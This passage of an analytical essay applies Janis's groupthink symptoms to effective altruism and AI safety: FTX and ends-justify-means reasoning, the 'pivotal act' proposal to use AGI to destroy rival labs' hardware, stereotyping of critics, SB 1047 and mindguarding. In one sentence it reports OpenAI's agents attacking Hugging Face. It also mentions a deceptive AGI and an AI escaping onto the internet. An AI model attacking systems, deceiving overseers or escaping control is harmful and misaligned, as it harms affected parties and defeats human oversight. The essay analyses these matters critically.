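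Bostrom himself drew a milder conclusion, that utilitarians, who judge an act by the total well-being it produces, should try to make technological progress safe rather than fast. Eliezer Yudkowsky went further in March 2023, writing that nuclear powers should accept some risk of a nuclear exchange if that was what it took to reduce the danger from large AI training runs. His argument doesn't depend on trillions of future people, because he thought that building superhuman AI under current conditions would most likely kill everyone now alive. He also made the proposal publicly, to governments, rather than leaving the moral question unsaid.

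### Replies from inside the movement

Effective altruists have several answers to this arithmetic, most of which they published before anyone accused them of excusing a fraud.

Some effective altruists rely on side constraints, which are rules against acts such as lying or stealing that hold even when breaking them would seem to do more good. Toby Ord, a philosopher who helped found the movement, wrote in *The Precipice* that people working on something immensely important are tempted to feel that they may do whatever it takes, and must never give in. He warned that one person acting without integrity could stain the whole cause. Ord later explained that he had built effective altruism around the uncontroversial parts of utilitarianism, chiefly that it is much better to help more people, and had left out the claim that nothing else matters.

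Utilitarians reply by distinguishing the standard that makes an act right from the method a person should use to choose one. A person who calculates the consequences of every act will make mistakes, many of them in his own favor, and so will often do worse than someone who simply keeps his promises. Ord noted that utilitarian philosophers have rejected constant calculation, which they call "naive utilitarianism", for 200 years.

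Another reply starts from moral uncertainty. Karnofsky (2022) pointed out in *EA is about maximization, and maximization is perilous* that effective altruists want to maximize "the good" but cannot define or measure it and disagree strongly about what it is. Anyone who maximizes the wrong thing, or nearly the right thing, will sacrifice whatever they left out. For example, Karnofsky argued that if 80% of the movement's utilitarians thought their theory required honesty and 20% thought it did not, the community would be unusually deceitful, and the deceivers might change the calculation for everyone else.

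Karnofsky thought effective altruists had unusually high integrity, but probably "despite utilitarianism" and because most were reasonable, moderate people. He warned that this integrity could be fragile as the movement grew. Two weeks later, Manheim (2022), in *"Doing Good Best" isn't the EA ideal*, replied that Karnofsky had been too generous and that the urge to maximize was already causing substantial damage. Another reader thought the stronger pressure was toward moderation, since effective altruists want ordinary lives and want to be liked.

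Karnofsky's essay appeared on September 2, 2022. It did not mention Sam Bankman-Fried, who was then the movement's most famous donor and whose company went bankrupt two months later.

### Sam Bankman-Fried and FTX

Bankman-Fried founded FTX, an exchange where customers bought and sold cryptocurrency, and Alameda Research, a firm that traded for its own profit. He said he was getting rich to give the money away, a strategy known as "earning to give." The philosopher William MacAskill, another founder of the movement, had urged it on him when he was a student. According to Ord, Bankman-Fried was a committed utilitarian before he heard of effective altruism.

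Bankman-Fried's fortune quickly changed the movement. 80,000 Hours, a career-advice organization that MacAskill co-founded, introduced him to its podcast listeners as the largest single source of money committed to effective altruist and longtermist projects. Ord recalled that Bankman-Fried had roughly doubled the committed funds. His foundation's Future Fund, which MacAskill advised without pay, planned to give between $100 million and $1 billion in 2022 to improve humanity's long-term prospects. That spring, Bankman-Fried led a $580 million investment in Anthropic.

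Sam Bankman-Fried was frank about his ethics in Conversations with Tyler's *Sam Bankman-Fried on Arbitrage and Altruism* (2022). The economist Tyler Cowen asked whether he was "a fairly pure Benthamite utilitarian" (after the philosopher Jeremy Bentham), and he agreed. He also felt "very strongly" that such a person should be neutral about risk to the welfare of society. Cowen then proposed a game with a 51% chance of creating a second Earth and a 49% chance of destroying everything, and asked whether he would keep playing, double or nothing.

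Each round of the game multiplies the expected number of Earths by 1.02, so the average after ten rounds is about 1.22. But the player has only a 1 in 840 chance of having 1,024 Earths and will almost certainly have none. When Cowen pointed out that repeated play would lead to extinction, Bankman-Fried replied that it might instead lead to "an enormously valuable existence".

FTX collapsed in November 2022. Neumeister (2026), in *Appeals court upholds FTX co-founder Sam Bankman-Fried's fraud conviction*, reports that customers lost about $8 billion, investors $1.7 billion and lenders $1.3 billion. A jury convicted Bankman-Fried of fraud and conspiracy in 2023. Judge Lewis Kaplan found that he had repeatedly committed perjury at the trial and sentenced him to 25 years in prison. An appeals court upheld the conviction in June 2026. It found that he had told customers their money was safe while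 spending it on real estate, political contributions and investments, and that he had falsified records to hide the transfers.

Law360's *2nd Circ. Backs Bankman-Fried's 25-Year Fraud Conviction* adds that the judges gave no weight to his claim that he could have repaid the customers, and that they upheld an order to forfeit $11 billion. Ord had reached the same moral conclusion in 2023, that taking the deposits would have been wrong even if the bets had paid off and every customer had got their money back.

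### How far the ideas explain the fraud

Judge Kaplan connected Bankman-Fried's philosophy to his crime. *Be careful what you announce about your expected value maximization* (Cowen, 2024) quotes the judge's description of a man "willing to flip a coin" over the survival of life on Earth alongside the relevant passage from Cowen's own interview with Bankman-Fried.

This view has some support. Bankman-Fried was not the only person at the top of the business who talked this way. Caroline Ellison, who ran Alameda, wrote in a flippant blog post that people who refuse double-or-nothing bets for fear of losing all their money are "lame and not EAs". People in the movement had also praised his attitude to risk, which 80,000 Hours introduced as a "totally rational but rarely seen" approach to philanthropy, according to *Clarifications on diminishing returns and risk aversion in giving*. A person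 who spends money on himself should prefer a certain $1 billion to a 10% chance of $15 billion, because he soon runs out of useful things to buy. A donor can keep finding people to help, so the gamble looks better because its expected value is $1.5 billion. 80,000 Hours later clarified the advice.

The argument for risk-neutral giving, even if correct, applies only to a donor's own money. FTX's customers had not agreed to the bet, and they stood to lose their savings if it failed and gain nothing if it succeeded. To justify taking their deposits, Bankman-Fried also had to believe that the good he would do excused the theft and the lies, a belief the movement's best-known writers had explicitly rejected.

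Bankman-Fried's motives may also have been ordinary. Buying real estate in the Bahamas does little to help the far future, and many people have committed fraud without any moral theory. Ord said in 2023 that he did not know how much of Bankman-Fried's conduct came from greed, vanity, pride, shame or a sincere wish to do good. But he suspected that Bankman-Fried was a naive utilitarian who had heard the standard cautions and dismissed them as "soft". In Clearer Thinking's *What should the Effective Altruism movement learn from the SBF / FTX scandal?* (2024), the interviewer raised with MacAskill the possibility that Bankman-Fried had never believed in the movement's principles at all.

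We cannot tell from one case how much the philosophy contributed. It probably encouraged his appetite for risk, and it may have helped him excuse his own conduct. It is clearer that the movement helped build his reputation, because its leaders have acknowledged this.

### "Value-aligned" as a moral credential

In 2022 Bankman-Fried was interested in helping Elon Musk buy Twitter, and MacAskill offered to introduce them. When Musk asked whether MacAskill vouched for him, MacAskill replied "Very much so!" and described Bankman-Fried as "Very dedicated to making the long-term future of humanity go well". MacAskill answered a question about a potential business partner's reliability by describing his goals.

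Carla Zoe Cremer had criticized this habit in a 2020 essay on the movement's forum. She noticed that effective altruists and their organizations constantly described people as "value-aligned" and wanted to hire, fund and work with them, but she could not find a public definition. As they used it, the phrase could mean supporting the movement, sharing its worldview or working on the problems it ranked highest. One of her examples was a 2017 post that described the leaders of the Centre for Effective Altruism as value-aligned with Open Philanthropy on helping the movement grow.

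Cremer accepted that like-minded people work together efficiently. She objected that members trusted one another because they belonged to the movement, and trusted its leaders even more. This let them dismiss outside critics without looking closely at the criticism. Members welcomed small disagreements, but disagreeing on a central point could mark a person as misaligned. She thought this would slowly destroy the movement's ability to notice its mistakes. She based the essay on her own experience since 2015 and said she did not know how widespread the problem was.

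The survey figures she collected show that members held similar moral views. In four surveys from 2014 to 2019, between 64% and 81% of effective altruists favored consequentialism, the family of theories (including utilitarianism) on which only outcomes matter. No more than 4% favored deontology, which centers on duties and rules, and no more than 7% favored virtue ethics, which centers on character. Among professional philosophers, the shares were 23%, 25% and 18%. The figures are old and cover effective altruists in general, not AI safety staff.

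Cremer thought the gap might exist because consequentialism is correct and effective altruists are quicker to see it, or because selection, shared reading or groupthink had produced the agreement. Readers replied that a movement devoted to doing as much good as possible will attract people who care most about outcomes. Self-selection seems the most likely explanation for most of the gap. Even so, a group with so few deontologists has fewer people who will object to a plan simply because it breaks a promise.

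Sharing a theory or a goal with someone is weak evidence that they tell the truth. Ord made this point after the collapse with a rough model in which character multiplies the good a person can do. A typical person has a multiplier of 1, and the range is about –5 to 5. A cheat therefore does far more harm with billions of dollars than with a small project. By that reasoning, the movement should have examined its richest donor's character more closely than anyone else's. *My updates after FTX* similarly argues that members should cooperate by default, but that they also need checks on people in influential positions and should not assume that someone is trustworthy because "they're an EA".

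### The pivotal act

Some people in AI safety have proposed a pivotal act, a single, enormous intervention that changes the world's course, which is far more drastic than a gamble with deposits. In the version that worries critics, the first group to build safe artificial general intelligence (AGI) uses it to stop everyone else from building their own. The usual shorthand is "melt all the chip factories".

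Critch (2022), in *"Pivotal Act" Intentions*, set out the argument, which he had heard from dozens of people.

1. AGI could cause human extinction unless its makers align it very carefully.
2. If the first group to build it safely lets other projects continue, one of them will probably build an unsafe version and kill everyone.
3. The first group should therefore use its AGI to destroy the other projects' hardware.

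Andrew Critch, an AI safety researcher, accepted the first claim and nearly all of the second, but denied that the third followed, because the argument assumes that a company has to do everything itself. In his view, a company on the way to AGI will probably develop other surprising abilities first. It can show these to influential outsiders who had doubted the danger, and they can then help to regulate the technology.

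He also thought the intention alone would do harm. A lab that planned to attack its rivals would need staff who were comfortable with hostility toward the rest of the world. They would cooperate badly with outsiders and come to suspect colleagues who questioned the plan. Once they had a powerful system, they would feel pressure to use it before anyone could stop them. Rival labs would hear of the plan from departing staff, fear for their own safety and race harder. The AGI might also be deceptive, so using it to invade other people's property would be dangerous even if the attack were justified.

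Critch favored developing ways to forcibly disable hardware in an emergency, such as an AI system escaping onto the internet, but he did not want AI companies to do the planning. In his follow-up, *Pivotal outcomes and pivotal processes*, he proposed that many people and institutions bring about the change through many smaller steps. He accepted that this would take more coordination but expected it to involve less extreme risks.

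In *Don't leave your fingerprints on the future*, Nate Soares (2022) of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute responded to the objection that a small group should not hold so much power. He agreed that a competent worldwide collaboration would be better. Since none existed, he thought the job of preventing catastrophe fell to whoever happened to be "at ground zero", and he doubted that a committee would do it well. Others who shared his view thought that an AGI would destroy the world within a few years unless somebody intervened, and that careful projects would already be slower than reckless ones and would have no time for extra steps.

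The disagreement is largely about whether visible danger would make governments and companies act in time. Events since 2022 provide some evidence for each side. The attack by OpenAI's agents on Hugging Face helped persuade Dario Amodei to call for slowing down, which is roughly what Critch hoped demonstrations would do. But only months earlier, Anthropic had complained that governments had done little despite growing evidence of danger.

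Critch had met at least a dozen people who were serious about the proposal, and he paraphrased them as calling it "the only morally right thing". Others said such things as jokes, and he could not always tell who was serious. The phrase resembles Janis's symptom, but the people Critch described thought poorly of AI companies and did not assume that a lab was good because it was theirs. Critch also judged that they were a minority and that the successful labs did not share their view. Most important, no group decided anything. Supporters and opponents argued publicly about whether a means was justified, and both addressed the moral objection.

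### Condemnations before and after the collapse

MacAskill published *A personal statement on FTX* within days of the company's collapse. He wrote that anyone who had deceived customers had "entirely abandoned the principles" of the movement. He also wrote that a clear-thinking effective altruist should strongly oppose "ends justify the means" reasoning, and that people who think they are the exception are "duping" themselves. He cited his own and Ord's books, Karnofsky's essay and the Centre for Effective Altruism's guiding principles to show that the movement had emphasized integrity for years.

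Some philosophers found this hard to believe. Daily Nous' *FTX, Moral Philosophy, Public Philosophy* (2022) questioned how a movement that grew out of utilitarianism could claim to have stressed common-sense moral limits. Prindle Institute's *FTX, Effective Altruism, and Ends Justifying Means* discussed the same apparent conflict. MacAskill can reply that he had published these limits before FTX collapsed. But most of these passages were general advice against dishonesty, which is easy to give.

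Other parts of the record were more embarrassing to the movement. MacAskill admitted that he had regarded worries about harmful misuse of its ideas as "speculative and unlikely", and that he was probably wrong. He wrote that he was ashamed if goodwill from those ideas had helped to hide a fraud. 80,000 Hours put a notice above its interview with Bankman-Fried, withdrawing its presentation of him as a good example. An employee of Forethought, a research organization MacAskill helped to start, compiled what MacAskill had said about Bankman-Fried before November 11, 2022, and asked readers to send in anything missing.

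Readers of MacAskill's statement disagreed about how much he should have noticed. Several pointed out that professional investors with far more financial expertise had missed the fraud. Others replied that MacAskill, unlike those investors, knew Bankman-Fried personally. One reader quoted a friend, a small-time crypto trader, who had said in August 2022 that Bankman-Fried came across as "a bit evil" while trying to look like the good guy. The friend still kept his money on FTX and lost most of his savings, so he distrusted Bankman-Fried's character without knowing of a crime. Some leaders had also heard complaints about Bankman-Fried's business ethics, and their handling of those complaints is partly a question about dissent.

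Ord has said that while the money was arriving, he worried it would make people's motives harder to trust, tie the movement to a disreputable industry and draw it into party politics. He found these harms hard to weigh against the benefits. His worries were mostly about what Bankman-Fried might do to the movement, and he says the collapse blindsided him.

This comes close to what Janis described. The people who accepted Bankman-Fried's money and vouched for him had written more about integrity than most donors and charities do, and some of them had misgivings about the money. They still seem to have largely assumed he was honest, partly because he was committed to the right cause. MacAskill's reply to Musk and his later admission are direct evidence of this.

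The verdict is **partial** because only one event passes the test, the decision by MacAskill and the Future Fund's other managers to build a large program on Bankman-Fried's money and let him benefit from their good reputation. Ordinary deception could also explain it, since he lied to everyone, including people who shared no moral cause with him. The counter-instances are strong and include the essays by Karnofsky, Manheim, Critch and Cremer, all published before the collapse. They keep the verdict from being clear, but it remains partial because none of these warnings led the people closest to Bankman-Fried to question him in time.

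## Stereotypes of outsiders: AI ethics scholars and sceptics

The fourth symptom on Janis's list is a stereotyped view of opponents as too evil to bargain with, or too weak or stupid to matter. His crudest example was the domino theory, the belief among President Johnson's advisers that a communist victory in South Vietnam would lead to others in country after country. They held it so firmly that hardly anyone could put a subtler view to them, and they overlooked how much the North Vietnamese wanted to keep China at a distance. The naval commanders in Hawaii also misjudged their opponent, picturing Japan as a midget that would not dare to strike a giant.

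A group can criticize its opponents harshly without stereotyping them. A skeptic can respond to a safety researcher who says their argument rests on a false assumption, but has no argument to answer if the researcher calls them ignorant, in denial or paid to disagree, even though the accusation may sometimes be true. A useful test is whether members can state the critic's best argument in words the critic would accept. The economist Bryan Caplan proposed a harder version, the ideological Turing test, in which a person tries to pass for someone who holds the opposing view. Tone alone proves little, since Tetlock found that leaders in the decisions Janis classed as failures were no harsher about their opponents than leaders in those he classed as successes.

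### Ethics scholars and skeptics

AI ethics scholars usually trace AI's present harms to the institutions that build and use the systems. Timnit Gebru, who founded the Distributed AI Research Institute (DAIR), and the linguist Emily Bender are among the best known. In 2021 they wrote an influential paper on the dangers of large language models with the computer scientist Margaret Mitchell and another colleague.

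Ethics scholars' main complaint about AI safety is that work on unlikely future catastrophes takes scarce talent, money and attention away from people whom AI is harming now, many of them in marginalized groups. Roytburg and Miller (2025) call this the distraction argument in *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research*. Engineers complain in turn that calls for justice or inclusion are often too vague to build into a system.

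Each side can answer the other's argument. The distraction argument, for example, depends on whether the two causes compete for the same resources. A grant from a donor who cares only about extinction takes no money from research on biased hiring software, but a regulator who spends a year on catastrophic risk may have no time for anything else.

Skeptics in machine learning doubt the danger itself. *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (Field, 2025) reports that Yann LeCun, a Turing Award winner, considers the chance of an existential catastrophe caused by AI effectively zero, while Roman Yampolskiy, a computer scientist who works on AI safety, puts it at 99%. The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus is a different kind of skeptic. He has long argued that language models are unreliable and that their makers oversell them, yet he signed the 2023 open letter calling for a pause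 in AI development, so it would be wrong to assume that all skeptics oppose restrictions on AI.

### How safety advocates describe their critics

Yampolskiy titled a 2021 paper about the skeptics "AI Risk Denialism", a term that likens them to people who deny climate change. Field makes the comparison directly, warning that "AI safety skepticism could be catastrophic" just as doubts about climate science delayed action, but adds that undue alarm could also do harm. Yampolskiy also argued that an expert in computer vision, for example, is not automatically an expert in AI safety. That is true, but a safety researcher could use it to dismiss almost any critic in machine learning without considering the criticism. Yampolskiy did consider the skeptics' objections, at least enough to sort them into types, and Field later used his categories in a survey.

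Evidence about how safety researchers regard ethics scholars is mostly secondhand. Euan McLean interviewed 17 AI safety experts for *Big Picture AI Safety* (2024) and asked what mistakes the community had made. Two said that many colleagues had been too quick to dismiss worries about racism, sexism and concentrated power because they considered extinction "infinitely more important".

Readers who discussed these interviews online disagreed about who was to blame. One commenter on *What mistakes has the AI safety movement made?* had heard that ethicists were "uncooperative" when safety researchers approached them, but added that "maybe we are just bad at politics and coalition-building". Another mostly blamed "a feeling of looking down on people".

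Gebru's own criticism of longtermism on Twitter drew similarly mixed responses. In one discussion among effective altruists, a participant asked for a kind and thoughtful reply to her and warned that personal attacks would make the movement look bad. Another complained about needless concessions to someone who would probably never be satisfied. That complaint comes close to Janis's description of an enemy with whom negotiation is pointless, but it was one person's comment and not part of a group decision.

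### The TESCREAL label

Gebru criticised the movement in a WIRED essay, "Effective Altruism Is Pushing a Dangerous Brand of 'AI Safety'". She and the philosopher Émile Torres, a former longtermist, then coined a broader label, TESCREAL, which stands for transhumanism, extropianism, singularitarianism, cosmism, rationalism, effective altruism and longtermism. Transhumanists want to enhance human abilities with technology, extropians and cosmists want to settle space and create new kinds of minds, and singularitarians expect a superhuman intelligence fairly soon. Rationalism here means the community that Eliezer Yudkowsky founded to help people reason better.

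In Truthdig's *What's Behind the Race to Create Artificial General Intelligence?*, Torres explains that the acronym TESCREAL began as a shorthand, because people such as Nick Bostrom had ties to so many of these movements that listing them all for each person was "unmanageable". Gebru says that she was mainly interested in "the eugenics angle of the whole AGI movement". Their joint paper, which DAIR's *The TESCREAL Bundle* introduces, traces the values behind much of the pursuit of AGI to the Anglo-American eugenics movement.

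The TESCREAL label has some basis in fact. Bostrom's Future of Humanity Institute shared offices with the Centre for Effective Altruism for years. Ozy Brennan, in *The “TESCREAL” Bungle*, rejects the label but accepts that it can help outsiders see assumptions behind Silicon Valley's arguments, such as the belief that human minds are not unique and that AI will be among the technologies that most shape the future. Brennan compares this to a medieval peasant hearing about American politics, who would notice how much Republicans and Democrats agree on, such as the idea that citizens should choose their leaders.

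Brennan objects that Torres treats people who share some of these assumptions as believers in a single creed. Many effective altruists worry about AI without accepting transhumanism. Gebru and Torres also apply the label both to Yudkowsky, who wants to halt AI research indefinitely, and to the venture capitalist Marc Andreessen, who thinks people who delay AI will be responsible for deaths it could have prevented. Torres supports a moratorium on AI research, and so agrees with Yudkowsky against Andreessen on perhaps the most urgent practical question. A reader who knew only the label would not expect this agreement. Globaïa, which published a guide to the paper, does caution that not everyone who works on AI holds these views.

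Brennan treats Torres more fairly than Torres treats the people the label covers, but not entirely fairly. Brennan quotes Torres at length and suggests that their real disagreement is about facts, chiefly whether AI is likely to drive humanity extinct within a few decades. But after conceding that Torres may have overstated the call "to slow down or completely halt further technological innovation", Brennan still takes it literally and asks what would happen to premature babies in intensive care.

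In these examples, ethics scholars tend to suspect safety researchers of holding a sinister ideology, and safety advocates tend to suspect their critics of ignorance or wishful thinking. Janis's definition covers both.

### Two fields that seldom write together

Roytburg and Miller measured how separate AI safety and AI ethics research are. They collected 102,329 papers from 12 conferences held between 2020 and 2025, and used keywords and a language model to pick out 6,442 on either subject. They then mapped co-authorship among the 4,564 authors with at least two of these papers, and found that 83.1% of collaborations were between people in the same field. This was true of 73.5% of collaborations involving safety researchers and 68.2% of those involving ethics researchers.

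The overall share of collaborations within a field is higher than either field's own share because a collaboration across the two fields counts once in the total but lowers the share of each field. Out of every 100 collaborations, about 47 were between two safety researchers, 36 between two ethics researchers and 17 between one of each. Safety researchers therefore took part in about 64 collaborations, 47 of them within their field, and ethics researchers in about 53, 36 of them within theirs. In total, about 83 of the 100 were within a field, compared with about 51 if the same people had chosen their co-authors without regard to field.

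The separation between the two fields is probably less complete than the 83% suggests. The three percentages are consistent only if they exclude the 2,328 authors, 51% of the network, whose papers used the vocabulary of both fields. Roytburg and Miller also warn that contact between the fields depends on a few well-connected people, because the top 1% of authors lie on 58% of the shortest paths between the two. But when they shuffled the field labels at random, the figure was still 52.9%, so most of this concentration has little to do with the dispute. Co-authorship also does not show what people think of one another. An expert in neural network robustness and an expert in employment discrimination might admire each other's work but have no reason to write a paper together.

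*Bridging the Gap in the Responsible AI Divides* (Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh, 2026) examined 3,555 papers, about half from AI safety and half from AI ethics. An AI model scored how seriously each paper dealt with the other field's positions and how far it combined the two fields' ideas. Of the papers the model could read in full, 95.4% did neither to any real extent.

In the remaining 163 papers, safety researchers appear less hostile than ethics scholars. Authors rejected the other field's framing outright in 26 ethics papers and 6 safety papers, and tried to build something that served both fields in 21 ethics papers and 38 safety papers. Ethics scholars also had substantive arguments for rejecting the safety framing. Some wrote that fears of losing control of AI assume abilities that existing systems often lack.

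These counts are somewhat uncertain. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh checked 272 of the scores by hand and at first agreed with the model only moderately. Agreement improved after they reread the disputed cases alongside the model's explanations, which may have swayed them. They also note that their collection may miss what people write on social media and LessWrong, where stereotypes are more likely to appear than in conference papers. Researchers can also show contempt for a field by ignoring it, although most people who write technical papers have no reason to discuss the other field.

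Eight of the experts McLean interviewed thought the AI safety community was too insular. Some wanted more contact with universities, and others thought researchers trained in mathematics and computer science undervalued the social sciences. Adam Gleave, who runs the research nonprofit FAR AI, said safety and ethics advocates mostly want the same things, such as independent audits and more testing before release. Holly Elmore, who campaigns for a pause in AI development, suspected that the insularity was deliberate and that rationalists had wanted to keep "dumb" people out. A reader who had not found it deliberate called the insularity "essentially a trauma response" to two decades of neglect by the scientific establishment.

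McLean chose the interviewees informally and asked them specifically about mistakes, so their answers do not show how common any view is. But they fit the history in Transformer's *The perils of AI safety’s insularity*, which describes how researchers worried about existential risk built their own intellectual world. This let them escape academia's "baggage", but perhaps also lost them "some of its strengths".

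The evidence is much stronger for insularity, one of Janis's conditions for groupthink, than for stereotyping. People who rarely work with their critics can still describe them accurately, though they have fewer chances to find out when their descriptions are wrong.

### How much skeptics know

Field wanted to know whether skeptics are unfamiliar with the arguments they reject. Field sent a survey to 1,090 people, mostly authors of papers at the machine-learning conference NeurIPS, and 111 replied. They rated their knowledge of several terms, including instrumental convergence, the idea that AI systems with very different goals would tend to seek the same means, such as staying switched on. Field reports that 63% had never heard of it or had only heard of it, while 21% knew it well or fairly well. The paper's abstract mistakenly says that only 21% had heard of it. Almost everyone knew logistic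 regression, a basic statistical method.

Respondents who knew the safety terms were somewhat more worried. Of those who knew about scalable oversight, the problem of supervising AI systems more capable than their supervisors, 15% agreed that people can always turn off an AI that behaves badly, compared with 41% of the rest. But the correlation between knowing about instrumental convergence and thinking that catastrophic risks are overstated was only –0.23, so one accounts for about 5% of the variation in the other. Even this weak correlation could be partly due to the safety researchers in the sample, about ten people at most, who knew the terms from their work and were much more worried than anyone else.

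Field suggests that skepticism may come more from unfamiliarity with the research than from disagreement with its premises. Several results count against this. Although most respondents did not know the term instrumental convergence, 51% agreed that advanced AI systems will develop drives for self-preservation and control, so some of them knew the idea without knowing the term. Each respondent also read a short passage. Some read a warning about AI and others read a news story that did not mention existential risk, but opinions barely changed in any group. If unfamiliarity were the main cause of skepticism, a good introduction should have changed more minds, though a reading of under five minutes is a weak test.

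Some respondents also raised objections that a safety researcher would have to answer. One thought the greater danger was slow damage to society from fake news, inequality and autonomous weapons. Another criticized forecasts that extend a trend without modeling what might stop it. The safety researchers knew less than their colleagues about some machine learning concepts, so a skeptic could in turn complain about gaps in their knowledge.

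Only about 10% of the people invited took part, and those already interested in AI safety were probably more likely to reply. If so, the survey understates how unfamiliar the terms are to researchers in general. Safety advocates are right that many experts don't know their vocabulary, but this doesn't show that an expert who disagrees has misunderstood.

### The reception of "AI as Normal Technology"

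The sceptics' most influential statement is *AI as Normal Technology*, which the Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor published in April 2025. The paper compares AI to electricity and the internet, which transformed society but were still tools. Narayanan and Kapoor meant the title as a description of current AI, a prediction about the foreseeable future and advice on how to treat the technology. A central part of their case is that people and institutions adopt a technology much more slowly than its inventors improve it.

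Narayanan and Kapoor faulted both utopian and dystopian writers for treating AI as something like a separate species. That is a fairly accurate description of safety advocates' view, though they might resent it. Field, who takes the risks seriously, also describes worried experts as thinking that future AI systems will be more like species than tools.

Journalists soon paired the essay with *AI 2027*, a scenario published the same month by the AI Futures Project, a California research group. In the scenario, AI agents outdo humans at virtually every task within two years. Programmable Mutter's *Understanding AI as a social technology* reports that the columnist Ezra Klein used the two as "two different visions of how these next years will unfold." Prospect's *Artificial intelligence isn’t magic. It’s just weird* (2025) resisted the comparison with electricity and called AI "far more unknowable".

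Scott Alexander, who co-wrote *AI 2027*, answered Narayanan and Kapoor in AI Futures Project's *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology*, calling the disagreement "paradigmatic". His group expected AI to begin improving itself within two to ten years, which would make the other side's "well it can't possibly do this" calculations irrelevant. Narayanan and Kapoor would hardly accept that phrase as a summary, because much of their argument is about the speed of adoption, not what AI can do. AI has since advanced very fast, which supports Alexander's side on capabilities but doesn't show that his side understood the people who disagreed.

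Still, the AI Futures Project treated Narayanan and Kapoor as serious opponents. Alexander's reply pointed readers to debates that Daniel Kokotajlo, the group's director, had held with each of them, and the two teams later wrote a joint article.

*AI is Not Normal Technology*, a 2026 rebuttal on LessWrong, was more dismissive. It said the essay it was rebutting was still popular "primarily because people would like it to be true, myself included". Attributing a belief to wishful thinking is a common way to avoid arguing against it, but this writer admitted to sharing the wish and went on to give counterarguments.

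### The fight over SB 1047

Safety advocates faced a more practical test in 2024, when they needed to know how strong their opponents were. That February, California state senator Scott Wiener introduced SB 1047, which would have required developers of the largest AI models to take safety precautions and made them liable for some catastrophic harms. The Center for AI Safety sponsored the bill and the legislature passed it, but Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it in September.

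Some supporters of SB 1047 attributed its opponents' views to financial interests. The computer scientist Scott Aaronson, in *In Support of SB 1047*, wrote of opponents who "all coincidentally have strong financial stakes in being left unregulated". When Nancy Pelosi, the former House speaker, opposed the bill, Mowshowitz's *AI #78* summarized the news as "Local Nvidia investor expresses opinion."

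AI companies and their investors had a financial interest, and it was reasonable to point that out. But the charge did not answer their objections or apply to every opponent. *A Victory for Innovation and Open Source*, published by the education company DeepLearning.AI after the veto, described many opponents as "champions of responsible AI". It argued that the bill mistakenly regulated a technology instead of its uses, but also resorted to a stereotype by asking for rules based on "science, not science-fiction". In *The Forces Behind Scott Wiener's Steadfast Defense of SB 1047*, the policy analyst Dean Ball accused Wiener of dismissing widespread resistance as just the "loudest voices".

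The supporters may have misjudged which opponents mattered. In *SB 1047 Our Side of the Story*, a post about the defeat on his blog Astral Codex Ten, Alexander called the public campaign by Andreessen's venture capital firm "dishonest". He thought that it got most of the attention on Twitter but was perhaps not the opponent with the most political influence. That would be a tactical mistake, and paying too much attention to a loud opponent is nearly the opposite of thinking him too weak to matter.

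Some opponents also worried that the safety side was too strong. Before the veto, Air Street Press, an investment firm's publication, complained in *California's AI bill was an avoidable disaster* that supporters of innovation had been "routinely outclassed in policy fights" and urged them to study their opponents' arguments.

The bill's backers also negotiated. According to *Things I learned making the SB 1047 documentary*, Anthropic was under pressure from employees who wanted to support the bill and from Amazon, a major investor with concerns about it. Anthropic asked for changes, and Mowshowitz, who favored the bill, wrote that the company had got most of what it wanted. When opponents published a poll with loaded questions, supporters worked out a fair wording with people from the other side. They had to describe the bill's disadvantages in terms its opponents would accept, which is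 almost exactly the test for whether a group is stereotyping its opponents.

### Counterarguments from inside the community

Some of the best statements of the skeptics' case come from people who share the community's concerns. In 2022 Katja Grace, who leads the research group AI Impacts, published a long list of counterarguments to the basic case that AI threatens humanity's survival. She divided the case into three claims: that superhuman AI systems will pursue goals, that those goals will be bad for people, and that the systems will then bring about a bad future. She gave reasons to doubt each one. For example, an AI system's values might differ from a person's only about as much as people's values differ from one another, and intelligence might help less in gaining power than the argument assumes. She also pointed out that the same reasoning seems to apply to large corporations, which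 can do more than any individual and do not share human values exactly, yet have not destroyed the world.

Someone with a stereotyped view of skeptics would have had difficulty writing Grace's list. The list does not prove that other members could pass the same test, and it covers the skeptics' arguments more than those of ethics scholars, whose complaint is largely about priorities and power. Gleave's remarks to McLean come closer to stating the ethics scholars' position but are much shorter.

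The symptom is **not shown**. Most of the belittling remarks came from bloggers and forum users who were not deciding anything together. The backers of SB 1047, who were shaping a decision, changed the bill to meet a critic's objections and agreed with the bill's opponents on the wording of a poll. Ball's complaint about Wiener is the best evidence for the symptom, but Ball was campaigning against the bill. Private messages from the campaign could change the verdict, since people are often ruder about opponents in private.

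## Pressure on dissenters, self-censorship and mindguards

A group can describe its outside critics fairly and still miss doubts among its own members. This can happen through three of Janis's symptoms. Pressure penalizes members for voicing doubts, self-censorship keeps them from voicing doubts, and mindguards stop voiced doubts from reaching the people who decide.

The symptoms reinforce one another. People who hear a leader mock a colleague's objection are more likely to withhold their own. Once most people keep quiet, the remaining objections look eccentric, and an adviser can feel justified in leaving them out of a briefing. The symptoms also differ in how easy they are to detect. Witnesses can report pressure, but only the person who kept quiet knows about self-censorship. Mindguarding is even harder to detect because the group doesn't know that anything is missing.

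Janis counted Secretary of State Dean Rusk as a mindguard, though Rusk threatened nobody, because he kept back objections to the Bay of Pigs landing. These were raised by his intelligence chief, his deputy Chester Bowles, and Edward R. Murrow, who ran the US Information Agency. Janis thought the three warnings might have strengthened Schlesinger's memorandum and led some of Kennedy's advisers to reconsider.

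### Mindguards, editors, moderators and lawyers

A mindguard keeps information from people who need it for a decision, because it would unsettle them, and they never find out. Withholding information isn't always a fault, though. An editor who rejects a weak essay tells the author, who can publish it elsewhere. A moderator who deletes an insult applies a public rule. A lawyer who advises a client to keep quiet doesn't keep the client from knowing anything.

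An editor can become a mindguard by rejecting an essay because it would annoy a donor, a moderator by treating any criticism of the leaders as rude, and a lawyer by advising board members not to share what they know with one another. It helps to ask who had the information, who held it back and who needed it but never learned it. If the people in charge heard a warning and gave it too little weight, that was poor judgment, not mindguarding.

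### The warnings from Alameda

The most serious known warnings to effective altruist leaders were about Sam Bankman-Fried, and the first came more than four years before FTX collapsed. He had started Alameda Research in the autumn of 2017 with Tara Mac Aulay, a former head of the Centre for Effective Altruism. Almost all the early staff were effective altruists, and Jaan Tallinn lent the firm $110 million in cryptocurrency.

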